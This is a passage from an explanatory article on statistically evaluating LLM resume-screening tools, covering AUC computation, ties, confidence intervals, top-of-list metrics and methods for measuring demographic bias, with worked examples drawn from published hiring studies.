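A finer scale breaks ties, but it doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. Girrbach and colleagues had models rate pairs of answers to the same question, where GPT-4 had preferred one of the two. The first two columns of figures below come from their results, and the last adds half of the ties to the wins, as an AUC would:

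| Model and scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | With half points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 51.2% |

If ties counted as zero, InternLM's performance would appear to double on the longer scale. With ties counted as half a point, it stayed almost exactly at chance, because InternLM broke its ties the wrong way about as often as the right way. Llama's extra distinctions were right more often than wrong, so they improved its AUC.

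Breaking ties can also create differences where none should exist. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had language models score resumes from 1 to 100. For each job, the resumes had the same qualifications and differed only in details such as hobbies and languages, so ideally all would have shared the top score. On average, a demographic group had a resume with the top score in 67% of jobs with Mistral Small, but in only 6.5% with GPT-5 mini. The prompt told the models to use the full range and be precise, but removing that instruction raised the figures only to 74.5% and 8.1%.

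### Getting more detail out of the same model

Averaging the scores from repeated calls can break ties without changing the scale. If one candidate gets 7, 7, 8 and another gets 7, 7, 6, the averages separate them. This works best above temperature 0, since at 0 most repeats return the same score.

A token-probability score gets similar information from a single call. Before a model writes its rating, it has assigned a probability to every possible number. The tester multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results:

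score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

Suppose the model rates one resume 6 with probability 0.1, 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.3. The score is 7.2. For another resume, the probabilities of 6 and 8 are swapped, and the score is 6.8. At temperature 0, the model would write "7" for both.

These small differences are informative. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o's most probable ratings on a 9-point scale tied in 17% of comparisons. Probability-weighted scores ranked the right text higher in 72% of those ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On a 99-point scale, ties between the most probable ratings rose to 20%, presumably because the model kept giving the same few numbers. The weighted scores tied in only 3% of comparisons on that scale, even after rounding to whole numbers.

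Girrbach and colleagues found that token-probability scores usually matched or beat ordinary 1–10 ratings, improving average accuracy by up to five percentage points. The method failed with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for rating, because Prometheus didn't follow the prompt. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities vary between runs, mostly those between 0.2 and 0.8, so the scores aren't perfectly repeatable. Some commercial providers don't disclose these probabilities.

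All of these results come from ratings of general text, so the gains for resumes may differ. The tester should compute the AUC from the scores that the employer will use. If recruiters see only whole numbers, an AUC computed from token probabilities overstates how well their tool ranks candidates.

### Computing one AUC per job

Most tests cover several jobs, and it may seem natural to put all the pairs into one calculation. This can make a model look good even if it knows nothing about the candidates. Suppose 100 people apply for job X, 50 of them suitable, and the model gives everyone an 8. Another 100 apply for job Y, 10 of them suitable, and everyone gets a 5. Within each job all comparisons are ties, so both AUCs are 0.5. In the pooled data there are 60 suitable and 140 unsuitable candidates, which makes 8,400 comparisons:

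| Comparison | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates from X | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Suitable from X, unsuitable from Y | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Suitable from Y, unsuitable from X | 500 | 0 |
| Both candidates from Y | 900 | 450 |

The total is 6,200 points, which gives a pooled AUC of 0.74. The model's scores reflect only that job X has more suitable applicants, which doesn't help a recruiter choose among them.

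Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula, here with jobs as the groups:

pooled AUC = λ × within-job AUC + (1 − λ) × between-job AUC

λ is the share of comparisons in which both candidates applied for the same job. In the example it is 0.40, the within-job AUC is 0.5 and the between-job AUC is 0.9. With 18 jobs, as in RecruitBench, λ would be only about 0.06 if the jobs were similar in size and selectivity.

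Bulut found a real case of this in research on mathematical problem-solving. Signals inside a language model after only four tokens appeared to predict whether it would solve a problem, with a pooled AUC of 0.849. But among attempts at the same problem, the AUC was 0.496. The signals reflected how hard the problem was and almost nothing about how the attempt was going.

Pooling can also make a good model look bad, as *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out. Suppose the model gives suitable candidates a 6 and unsuitable ones a 4 for job X, but a 9 and a 7 for job Y. It ranks the candidates for each job perfectly, yet with the same numbers of applicants as before, the pooled AUC is 0.46.

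The better approach is to compute an AUC for each job and average the results. Online advertising has used a version of this since at least 2017, when *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) proposed a "group AUC" for predicting which ads people would click. Group AUC leaves out groups in which every outcome is the same, and gives busier groups more weight. A tester must also leave out jobs that have no suitable candidates or no unsuitable ones, because there is nothing to compare. A plain average shows how the model does on a typical job, while weighting by the number of applicants shows how it does for a typical applicant. The tester should say which one they used, because *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that software libraries compute different versions, sometimes labelled only "AUC".

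A pooled AUC is still relevant if the employer applies one cut-off to every job, because scores must then be comparable across jobs. It should appear alongside the per-job average, which measures how well the model ranks candidates for the same job.

### How precise the AUC is

A different sample of candidates would have given a different AUC, so the tester should attach an interval. Hanley and McNeil derived a formula for the standard error, which measures how much the AUC varies from sample to sample. With *A* for the AUC, *n*₁ for the number of suitable candidates and *n*₀ for the number of unsuitable ones:

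SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

*Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*)

*Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

*Q*₁ approximates the probability that two random suitable candidates both outscore the same unsuitable one, and *Q*₂ the probability that one suitable candidate outscores two random unsuitable ones. The formula includes them because comparisons that share a candidate aren't independent. If one unsuitable candidate gets an unusually high score, many comparisons come out wrong at once.

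The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUC. For Hanley and McNeil's 109 CT images, the standard error is about 0.033, and the interval around the AUC of 0.893 runs from 0.83 to 0.96. At the chance level, the formula simplifies to SE² = (*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₀), which gives these margins:

| Suitable | Unsuitable | 95% interval around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | ±0.06 |
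| 50 | 50 | ±0.11 |
| 20 | 20 | ±0.18 |
| 10 | 390 | ±0.18 |
| 5 | 5 | ±0.38 |

With 200 pairs of each label, a useless model would usually get an AUC between 0.44 and 0.56. With five of each, it could easily get 0.80. The number of pairs with the rarer label limits the precision. In the fourth row, 400 pairs with only ten suitable candidates give no more precise an AUC than 40 evenly divided pairs.

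The formula needs only the AUC and the two counts, so readers can apply it to published results. DeLong's method, also common, needs the individual scores. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the two on 40 data sets and found close agreement, with the largest differences where one class had only eight or sixteen members. In very small tests, the simple interval can also include impossible values. For the eight candidates it runs from 0.44 to 1.12, although no AUC can exceed 1.

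A more common problem is that the formula assumes independent candidates, and versions of the same resume aren't independent. Suppose a tester writes ten suitable and ten unsuitable resumes and makes 40 versions of each with different names. With 400 suitable and 400 unsuitable candidates, the formula gives a margin of ±0.04 at the chance level. But if all versions of a resume get nearly the same score, the test effectively has only ten candidates of each kind, and the margin is ±0.26. The calculated margin is also too small when the tester makes repeated calls for the same resume and counts each call as a new candidate.

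The solution is to resample whole resumes, a form of the bootstrap. The tester draws resumes at random from the test set, each with all its versions, and puts each one back after drawing it, until there are as many suitable and as many unsuitable resumes as in the original set. The tester then computes the AUC of the new set, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results.

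If the test covers several jobs and the tester wants to know how the model would do on others, the tester should draw whole jobs, each with all its candidates. Chen and Xiao did this 10,000 times with their 17 occupations. The interval was 0.746 to 0.814 for Llama 3.1 8B with its template and 0.470 to 0.630 for Qwen2.5 7B. They describe these intervals as exploratory because 17 occupations are few to draw from, even though the test included 1,250 comparisons.

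### The top of the list

Models with equal AUCs can differ considerably at the top of the list, where an employer picks people to interview. Suppose ten of the 100 applicants for a job are suitable, and the employer has ten interview slots. Model A puts five suitable candidates first, then 20 unsuitable ones, then the other five suitable ones. Model B puts ten unsuitable candidates first and all ten suitable ones directly after them. Both models rank the suitable candidate higher in 800 of the 900 possible pairs of one suitable and one unsuitable candidate, so both have an AUC of 0.89. But an employer who interviews the top ten would meet five suitable candidates using model A and none using model B.

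Three other measures show the difference:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Partial AUC, as a share of its maximum | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average precision | 0.64 | 0.33 |

Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* candidates who are suitable, with *k* set to the number of interviews. It is easy to explain to an employer, but it depends on how many suitable people applied. If only three did, even a perfect model gets 0.3 at *k* = 10. Recall at *k*, the share of all suitable candidates who make the top *k*, avoids that problem, but its chance level depends on the number of candidates. *CONFIT v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models reorder 20 preselected resumes for each job and measured recall at 10. GPT-5 reached 65%, while a random order would get 50% on average.

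The partial AUC is the area under only the left part of the ROC curve. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004) introduces it to radiologists, who have long used it alongside the full area. In the table, it covers the part of the curve where the model accepts at most 10% of the unsuitable candidates. A random ranking would get about 0.05 of the maximum area there. Unlike precision, the partial AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but the tester has to choose the limit in advance because a different limit could favor a different model.

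Average precision requires no such choice. For every suitable candidate, the tester computes the precision of the list down to that person, then averages the results, so mistakes near the top lower the score the most. Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026*, used the mean of this score over all jobs to compare systems in a competition on matching resumes to vacancies.

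Ties are especially troublesome at the top of the ranking. Suppose 25 candidates share the highest score, 15 of them are suitable, and there are ten slots. Precision at 10 then depends on which ten the software lists first. Some test files list all the suitable candidates before the unsuitable ones, and a program that keeps this order will report 1.0. The tester should compute the precision that a random draw of ten from the tied candidates would give on average, which here is 0.6.

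## Deciding whether the model beats chance, and what follows for bias findings

An AUC above 0.5 doesn't by itself show that a model can rank candidates, because random scores also land above 0.5 about half the time. If the whole 95% interval lies above 0.5, the model very probably beats chance. In small tests, where that interval can mislead, a permutation test is safer. The tester keeps the scores fixed, shuffles the labels at random, recomputes the AUC, and repeats this several thousand times. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the scores, the results show which AUCs chance alone can produce. If the test covers several jobs, the tester shuffles the labels within each job.

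The eight candidates in the first section gave an AUC of 0.78. There are 70 ways to assign four "suitable" labels to eight candidates, and 10 of them give an AUC of 0.78 or more. Random labelling would therefore give an AUC this high one time in seven, so eight candidates are too few to show that this model ranks candidates better than chance.

### Iso and colleagues: matching first, then bias

Iso and colleagues measured how well twelve models matched candidates to jobs before they measured bias. Their resumes and job descriptions came from Machamp, a proprietary data set of real documents in which every candidate–job pair has a label. They sorted the jobs into 40 occupations and drew ten pairs at random from each, five matched and five unmatched, or 400 in all. Then they changed the candidate's name to suggest a gender and a racial group, and the college to an Ivy League university, a historically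 Black college, a women's college or a lesser-known one. This produced 80 versions of each pair, or 32,000 in all, and the twelve models gave them 384,000 scores.

LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, Mistral v0.1 and Yi-34B had AUCs of around 0.50, while GPT-3.5-turbo, from the same period, reached about 0.80. Most later models, including LLaMA-3, LLaMA-3.1, Yi-1.5 and GPT-4o, reached about 0.90. Mistral v0.2 reached about 0.80, but the newer v0.3 did worse.

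With 200 matched and 200 unmatched pairs, the margin of error is about ±0.06 for an AUC of 0.50, ±0.04 for 0.80 and ±0.03 for 0.90. The 80 versions of each pair don't narrow it much, because they share most of their text. These three AUCs are therefore clearly different, but the test can't rank the models near 0.90 against each other. Half the pairs in every occupation match, so a model can't raise its AUC just by scoring some occupations higher than others.

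To measure bias, Iso and colleagues used linear regression with L1 regularization, also known as the lasso. The regression predicts a model's scores from the candidate's gender, race and type of college. Each attribute has a weight, which is the number of points it adds or subtracts compared with a reference group, such as men or White candidates. The method picks the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

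Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + λ × Σ |weight|

The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an attribute hardly improves the predictions, the penalty reduces its weight to exactly zero. Iso and colleagues counted an attribute as a source of bias if its weight was not zero.

By this measure, LLaMA-1 had a gender bias in about 60% of occupations and a racial bias in about 80%. The GPT models had no clear bias of either kind. College-related bias was more persistent, rising from 20% of occupations (8 of 40) in LLaMA-3 to 40% (16 of 40) in LLaMA-3.1, although both models matched candidates well. An employer who updates a model therefore has to repeat the bias test even if the AUC hasn't changed.

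### How much the bias percentages mean

These percentages are based on counts of occupations and don't measure the size of the bias. Iso and colleagues also give average weights for groups of occupations. For LLaMA-3.1, the largest average effect of a women's college or a historically Black college was 0.034 points on the 1-to-10 scale. An effect of that size would rarely change a decision, but opposite effects in different occupations may have canceled out, and the averages don't cover lesser-known colleges. For LLaMA-1, the averages were much larger, up to 0.46 points in favor of graduates of historically Black colleges.

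Some of LLaMA-1's apparent bias could be noise. Suppose a model gives random scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each occupation has 800 scores, about 400 under men's names and 400 under women's. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2 × √(1/400 + 1/400) = 0.14 points, so gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 would be common without any bias. Whether such gaps count as bias depends on the penalty. Race has three weights per occupation (Asian, Black and Hispanic) and gender only one, so noise would also produce apparent racial bias in more occupations than apparent gender bias.

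The directions of LLaMA-1's weights fit this explanation but don't prove it. Hispanic candidates gained 0.31 points on average in occupations with few White workers and lost 0.09 in those with many. Iso and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-1 favored women in female-dominated occupations, perhaps counterbalancing bias in society. But the average weight in those occupations was only 0.004 points, compared with 0.12 in balanced occupations. A tester can measure the noise directly by shuffling the names among the versions of each resume and rerunning the regression, since any "bias" that remains is due to chance.

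A different problem is that the list of names puts some names under the wrong gender. Three of the five Mexican names on the men's list are women's names (Lucía, Juana and Blanca), and the women's list includes Eugenio, Rodrigo and Renato. The Ghanaian lists have similar errors, with Joanna among the men and Benjamin among the women. These errors would make a model that consistently favored men look closer to neutral than it was.

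The study reports bias by occupation, but each occupation also has too few pairs to check accuracy. Five matched and five unmatched pairs allow only 25 comparisons, and a model that scored pairs at random would reach an AUC of 0.80 or more in about 7.5% of such tests, or about three of the 40 occupations. The data are therefore insufficient to determine whether the models were biased mainly in the occupations where they matched badly.

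### What newer tests show

The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models perform at chance much less often when the candidates differ clearly. Castleman and colleagues tested three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pairs of resumes in which one was known to be better. The models picked the better resume in 82% to 93% of pairs that differed by one qualification, and in 98% or 99% of pairs that differed by three. On RecruitBench, where recruiters had already removed the weak candidates, GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt still reached only 0.62.

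Newer bias tests partly contradict the older results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to call a candidate for a phone screen, using pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, in which Iso and colleagues found no clear bias, answered yes 2.1 percentage points more often for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones, and 1.9 points more often for men than for women. Models from 2024 onward had either no significant gap or a gap in the opposite direction, of up to 3.0 points in favor of Black-sounding names and 5.8 points in favor of women's names.

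Sample size may explain the disagreement over GPT-3.5-turbo. In 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman, the model accepted only the man 1,750 times and only the woman 827 times. In 400 such pairs, roughly what Iso and colleagues had in one occupation, the same rates would give about 15 pairs where it accepted only the man and 7 where it accepted only the woman. An unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven 13% of the time by chance. A small bias can easily go undetected in a sample that small, and the lasso penalty makes this more likely.

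The result also depends on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 resumes. Each resume had versions for women and men with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the men's versions a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether it acted as a regular recruiter or as a senior expert. The models also recommended jobs, and these leaned only slightly towards managerial roles for men, although GPT-4o-mini's top five jobs for the two versions overlapped only partly. Part of the salary gap came from differences in how the versions described the candidate, such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. But when the researchers gave both versions of 300 resumes the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate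 in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, and in one of four acting as a senior expert. A model with unbiased match scores may therefore still be biased in its salary estimates.

### Does a chance-level AUC make bias findings irrelevant?

If a model can't tell suitable from unsuitable candidates, asking whether it is biased may seem pointless. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that people can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a product that works, but a product that doesn't work "does not deserve its spot on the market." How far this argument applies to resume screening depends on the decision being made.

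The argument holds for an employer deciding whether to adopt a model. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are suitable and there are 20 interview slots. A model at the chance level would select about six suitable people on average. A lottery would do the same, and it is cheaper and has no bias. The employer therefore has no reason to adopt the model even if it is fair, and any bias is a further reason to reject it.

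The argument also holds for a finding of no bias. Random or constant scores would pass most bias tests, so passing is no evidence that the model judges people fairly. Raji and colleagues observed that audits of hiring tools mostly checked the four-fifths rule, which random scores could pass, and rarely mentioned whether the tool had been shown to work.

This problem can also arise with a model that beats chance. Castleman and colleagues let models answer that neither candidate was better. When equally qualified candidates came from different groups, Llama 3.3 70B correctly chose neither 96% to 99% of the time. But it also chose neither in 57% of pairs of real resumes in which one candidate was better. It picked the better candidate in the other 43% and almost never picked the weaker one, so it would score about 0.72 if each refusal earned half a point. Its apparent even-handedness came largely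 from avoiding a choice. An employer who needs a shortlist has to make the model choose, and should repeat the bias test without the option of choosing neither.

By contrast, a null result is more informative when the model responds to qualifications. Roy and colleagues scored every resume under 80 Indian names and found no significant difference between surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames. All four of their models usually lowered their 0–100 scores when a resume lost a required qualification, so the null result wasn't due to the models ignoring qualifications. Individual scores still varied widely. One model scored the same resume, with a required qualification removed, 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In other cases the protected surname got the higher score. Such gaps are easy to find among thousands of scores, and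 they are better evidence of unstable scoring than of bias against a group.

The argument fails for a tool already in use. Suppose a model gives every candidate a random score from 1 to 10 and then adds two points for men. Of 500 men and 500 women, 300 men and 200 women would be expected to reach a cut-off of 7, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If equal shares of both groups are suitable, the AUC is 0.5, so the model puts women at a disadvantage without helping the employer. An employer would normally defend such a gap by showing that the scores relate to the job, but a chance-level AUC undermines that defense.

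Tools that don't work can do serious harm. Raji and colleagues describe Michigan's MIDAS system, which falsely accused people of unemployment fraud in more than 20,000 cases. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) argue that organizations should consider validity when deciding whether to build a tool for high-stakes decisions. If an invalid tool is already rejecting people, any bias is harder to excuse, and the employer needs to know whom the tool has harmed.

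### Bias can raise or lower the AUC

Bias can itself change the AUC, so testing accuracy first and bias second can mislead. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 30 of the men and 70 of the women are suitable. A model ranks candidates perfectly within each group but puts every man above every woman. Each of the 70 suitable women ranks below all 70 unsuitable men, so the model gets 4,900 of the 10,000 comparisons between suitable and unsuitable candidates wrong. Its AUC is 0.51, where chance is 0.5. Anyone who stopped there would reject a model that can judge qualifications but has one large, possibly correctable bias.

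Conversely, a model can beat chance without looking at candidates' qualifications. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are suitable, and a model gives every man an 8 and every woman a 5. Its AUC is 0.60, because a random suitable candidate is more likely to be a man than a random unsuitable one is. With enough candidates, this model would pass any test against chance. In both examples, computing the AUC separately for women and men reveals the problem, since it is 1.0 for each group in the first example and 0.5 for each in the second.

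### What to rule out before calling a model useless

A low AUC can come from the test as well as from the model. The simplest cause is a small sample. If 20 suitable and 20 unsuitable candidates give an AUC of 0.55, the confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.73. That test is too small to show whether the model is useless or better than anything Sood measured on real candidates.

Random label errors can't lower a good model's AUC to 0.5 unless the labels contain no information. A formula from Menon and colleagues, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues also derived, can be used to calculate the true AUC from the observed one. If half the candidates are suitable, an observed AUC of 0.56 corresponds to a true AUC of 0.60 when 20% of the labels are wrong and 0.80 when 40% are wrong.

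Label errors can lower the AUC, and so can very similar candidates. A tester can check for both problems by running a stronger model on the same pairs. In the study by Iso and colleagues, several models reached about 0.90. If label errors are random, a score that high requires the two error rates, α and β, to add up to no more than about 0.2. With those error rates, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would have scored at least 0.74. Therefore, neither the labels nor the choice of candidates can explain why LLaMA-1 scored 0.50.

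The prompt might explain the AUCs of 0.50. Meta released LLaMA-1 as a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so a long list of instructions ending with a request for a rating doesn't suit it. LLaMA-2, Mistral v0.1 and Yi-34B came in both base and chat versions, and the names that Iso and colleagues give don't show which they used. Chen and Xiao, whose models did much better with the proper chat template, warn against treating poor results without it as proof that a model can't do the task. The AUCs show that these models failed with this prompt, and an employer using the same setup would have had the same failure. With a few worked examples in the prompt, or with the right template, some of the models might have done better.

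A quick way to catch faults in the setup is to score some obvious pairs, such as an experienced nurse with a nursing job and with an accounting job. If the model doesn't score the good matches higher, the cause is probably a broken prompt, a reversed scale or a bug in the software that reads its answers.

A shortlist can be useful even if the model's true AUC is 0.5. If a model ranked five of ten suitable applicants above all the unsuitable ones and the other five below them, its AUC would be 0.5, but an employer with five interview slots would meet five suitable people. This pattern is unlikely, but checking the top of the list would reveal it.

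### Why no single AUC is good enough

Medical researchers often call AUCs above 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 "good" or "excellent". White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, found that these thresholds have no scientific basis and that researchers disagree about them. For example, one scheme calls an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7 "acceptable", and another calls it "poor". Researchers are also tempted to adjust their analysis until the AUC passes a threshold. Among 306,888 AUC values from medical abstracts, White and colleagues found more than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and fewer than expected just below. Companies that sell hiring software are likely to face the same temptation.

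What an AUC is worth depends on how many applicants are suitable and how many the employer can interview. The table assumes that the scores of suitable and unsuitable candidates follow bell curves of equal width:

| AUC | Suitable among those selected: 10% of applicants suitable, top 10% selected | Suitable among those selected: 50% of applicants suitable, top 50% selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% |
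| 0.6 | 17% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 82% |

For the selective employer, even a model with an AUC of 0.7 more than doubles the share of interviewees who are suitable, compared with choosing at random. But with an AUC of 0.9, nearly half of the people this employer interviews are still unsuitable.

A more useful question is whether the model does better than the employer's current method on the same candidates. On RecruitBench, an AUC of 0.685 was a clear improvement over keyword rules, which scored 0.545, but it might be no improvement over an experienced recruiter, whom Sood didn't test. Even an AUC of 0.95 on an easier set of candidates wouldn't show whether the model was better than the employer's current method.

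### Combining the two results

In the table below, "at chance" means the interval around the AUC includes 0.5 and excludes any value that would be useful. A "modest" AUC beats chance but isn't clearly better than the present method, and a "high" one is clearly better. If the interval includes both 0.5 and useful values, the tester needs more candidates before using the table. "No bias found" means the test was large enough to rule out a gap that would matter. If the test was too small for that, the result belongs in the last column.

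| AUC | Bias found | No bias found | Bias too uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | Don't adopt. If the tool is in use, stop and review the people it rejected. Check whether bias is causing the low AUC. | Don't adopt. Random scores would pass the same test. | Don't adopt. Continue the bias test only if the tool has already affected applicants. |
| Modest | Keep the present method. Check whether the AUC stays above 0.5 within each group. | Adopt only if the tool saves time or money and selects no worse than the present method. | Keep the present method. A larger bias test is worthwhile only if the savings would be considerable. |
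| High | Find the cause, correct it and repeat both tests before adopting. | Try it out on real applicants and keep checking. | Test more candidates from the smaller groups before adopting. |

LLaMA-1 belongs in the top left cell because it had an AUC of 0.50 and many surviving weights, unless the bias is noise. LLaMA-3.1 belongs in the bottom left if its AUC of 0.90 is better than that of the employer's present method, though its average college effects were so small that the employer might reasonably decide they don't matter. The GPT-4o result from Anzenberg and colleagues belongs in the last column because its margin of error is wide.

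## Measuring bias in the same scores

The scores used to calculate an AUC can also show whether a model treats groups differently, even if the AUC itself does not.

### A penalty that barely changes the AUC

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and 25% of each group are suitable. The scores of suitable and unsuitable candidates each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and suitable candidates score 1 point higher on average. Now subtract 0.3 from every score in group B, and let the employer select the top 25% of all applicants:

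| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of all candidates together | 0.760 | 0.758 |
| AUC within group A | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| AUC within group B | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Suitable from A against unsuitable from B | 0.760 | 0.821 |
| Suitable from B against unsuitable from A | 0.760 | 0.690 |
| Selection rate of group A | 25% | 29.2% |
| Selection rate of group B | 25% | 20.7% |
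| Group B's impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The penalty puts group B's impact ratio well below four-fifths, yet the overall AUC falls by only 0.002. With 2,000 applicants, the AUC's margin of error is about ±0.03, so nobody would notice the drop. The AUC within group B doesn't change, because everyone's score in the group falls by the same amount and their order stays the same.

The fourth and fifth rows do show the penalty. They are cross-group AUCs, which Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou introduced in 2019 under the name xAUC, in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. A cross-group AUC is the probability that a random suitable candidate of one group scores above a random unsuitable candidate of the other, with ties counting one half. In symbols, with *s* for a suitable candidate's score and *u* for an unsuitable one's:

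AUC(A, B) = P(*s*_A > *u*_B) + ½ P(*s*_A = *u*_B)

Kallus and Zhou measured unfairness as the difference between AUC(A, B) and AUC(B, A), which is 0.13 here. The overall AUC does not show this difference because it averages the two, and suitable people in group A gain almost exactly as much as suitable people in group B lose.

### Impact ratios

An impact ratio is usually the easiest bias figure to get because it needs no labels, but it depends heavily on the share of candidates the employer selects. With the same 0.3-point penalty, group B's ratio would be 0.63 if the employer took the top 10%, 0.80 for the top 50% and 0.89 for the top 75%. The ratio therefore falls below the four-fifths threshold only when the employer is selective enough.

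Changing the cut-off can even reverse the direction of a disparity. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5, using their resumes and interview transcripts. With a cut-off of 5, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, but with a cut-off of 4, it selected White applicants more often. With a cut-off of 3, it selected all three groups at nearly equal rates.

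This kind of reversal happens when one group's scores are more spread out. Say 25% of group B get a 5, 45% a 4 and 30% a 3, while 20% of group A get a 5, 60% a 4 and 20% a 3. More of group B pass at a cut-off of 5 (25% against 20%), but more of group A pass at a cut-off of 4 (80% against 70%), and everyone passes at 3. Some of the reversal in the Texas data could also be due to chance, since the estimates were imprecise.

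Gaebler and colleagues could not tell from these ratios whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications. They had no labels either. They looked at the ratings informally and found that the highest-rated applicants generally had more experience, but they did not measure how well the model ranked suitable applicants above unsuitable ones.

An average impact ratio over many jobs can also hide large differences between individual screenings. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) compared equally qualified candidates by putting 80 names that signaled Black or White women or men on real resumes. Three language models then ranked the resumes by how closely the text matched each job description. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed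 the data and, for one of the models, GritLM, compared Black men with White men among the top 50 candidates. The average impact ratio was 0.763, with a narrow interval of 0.759 to 0.768, but single screenings ranged from 0.042 to 1.0. The ratio was below 0.8 in 55% of screenings and below 0.666, a stricter standard for calling a gap discriminatory, in 21%.

Some screenings excluded almost all of one group, though the average alone would have made the disparity look mild and uniform. But chance can also produce low ratios, because Wilson and colleagues always divided the lower selection rate by the higher one, so any random imbalance pushes the ratio below 1. If coin tosses filled 50 places from two large groups of equal size, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in about 48% of screenings. Real rankings aren't independent coin tosses, because versions of the same resume tend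 to score alike. Still, much of the 55% could arise without any racial preference.

The original study has better evidence on which group the scores favor. In one set of its tests of the top 10% of candidates, White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of those tests and Black names in 8.6%. Chance alone would not produce such a large difference. A tester should therefore keep the same group in the numerator when averaging impact ratios, so that random imbalances can cancel out.

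### Name-swap tests

Swapping names comes from experiments on human employers, in which researchers sent matched applications under different names and counted the replies.

The names should signal only the intended group. A single name can also suggest an age or a social class, so testers use several per group. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested models on hiring in Japan, tried every resume with each of twelve men's and twelve women's names. Gaebler and colleagues chose twenty full names for each combination of race and gender and made eight versions of each Texas application. They changed pronouns and titles to match, replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities picked at random, and removed contradictory details such as a mention of a husband. They then asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers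 matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. This check would have caught the misplaced names in the study by Iso and colleagues.

The tester then scores every version and averages the differences between versions of the same resume. To get the margin of error, the tester resamples whole resumes, as with the AUC.

Gaebler and colleagues ran the test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, replaced the school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines.

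Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found a small gap in favor of White-sounding names in a GPT-3.5 model. They asked the model for a yes or no on profiles for various jobs, whereas Gaebler and colleagues asked for a rating of real teaching applications. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model. An employer can't assume that a name-swap result for one model and task will hold for a different model or task.

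Measured bias also depends on how many candidates the model sees at once. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models chose women's resumes more often than men's when they compared two equally qualified candidates, but came closer to parity when they scored each resume separately. This may be because a forced choice magnifies small preferences. If a model always scores women 0.1 points higher than equally qualified men on a 10-point scale, the gap in scores is tiny, but the model will choose the woman in every such pair.

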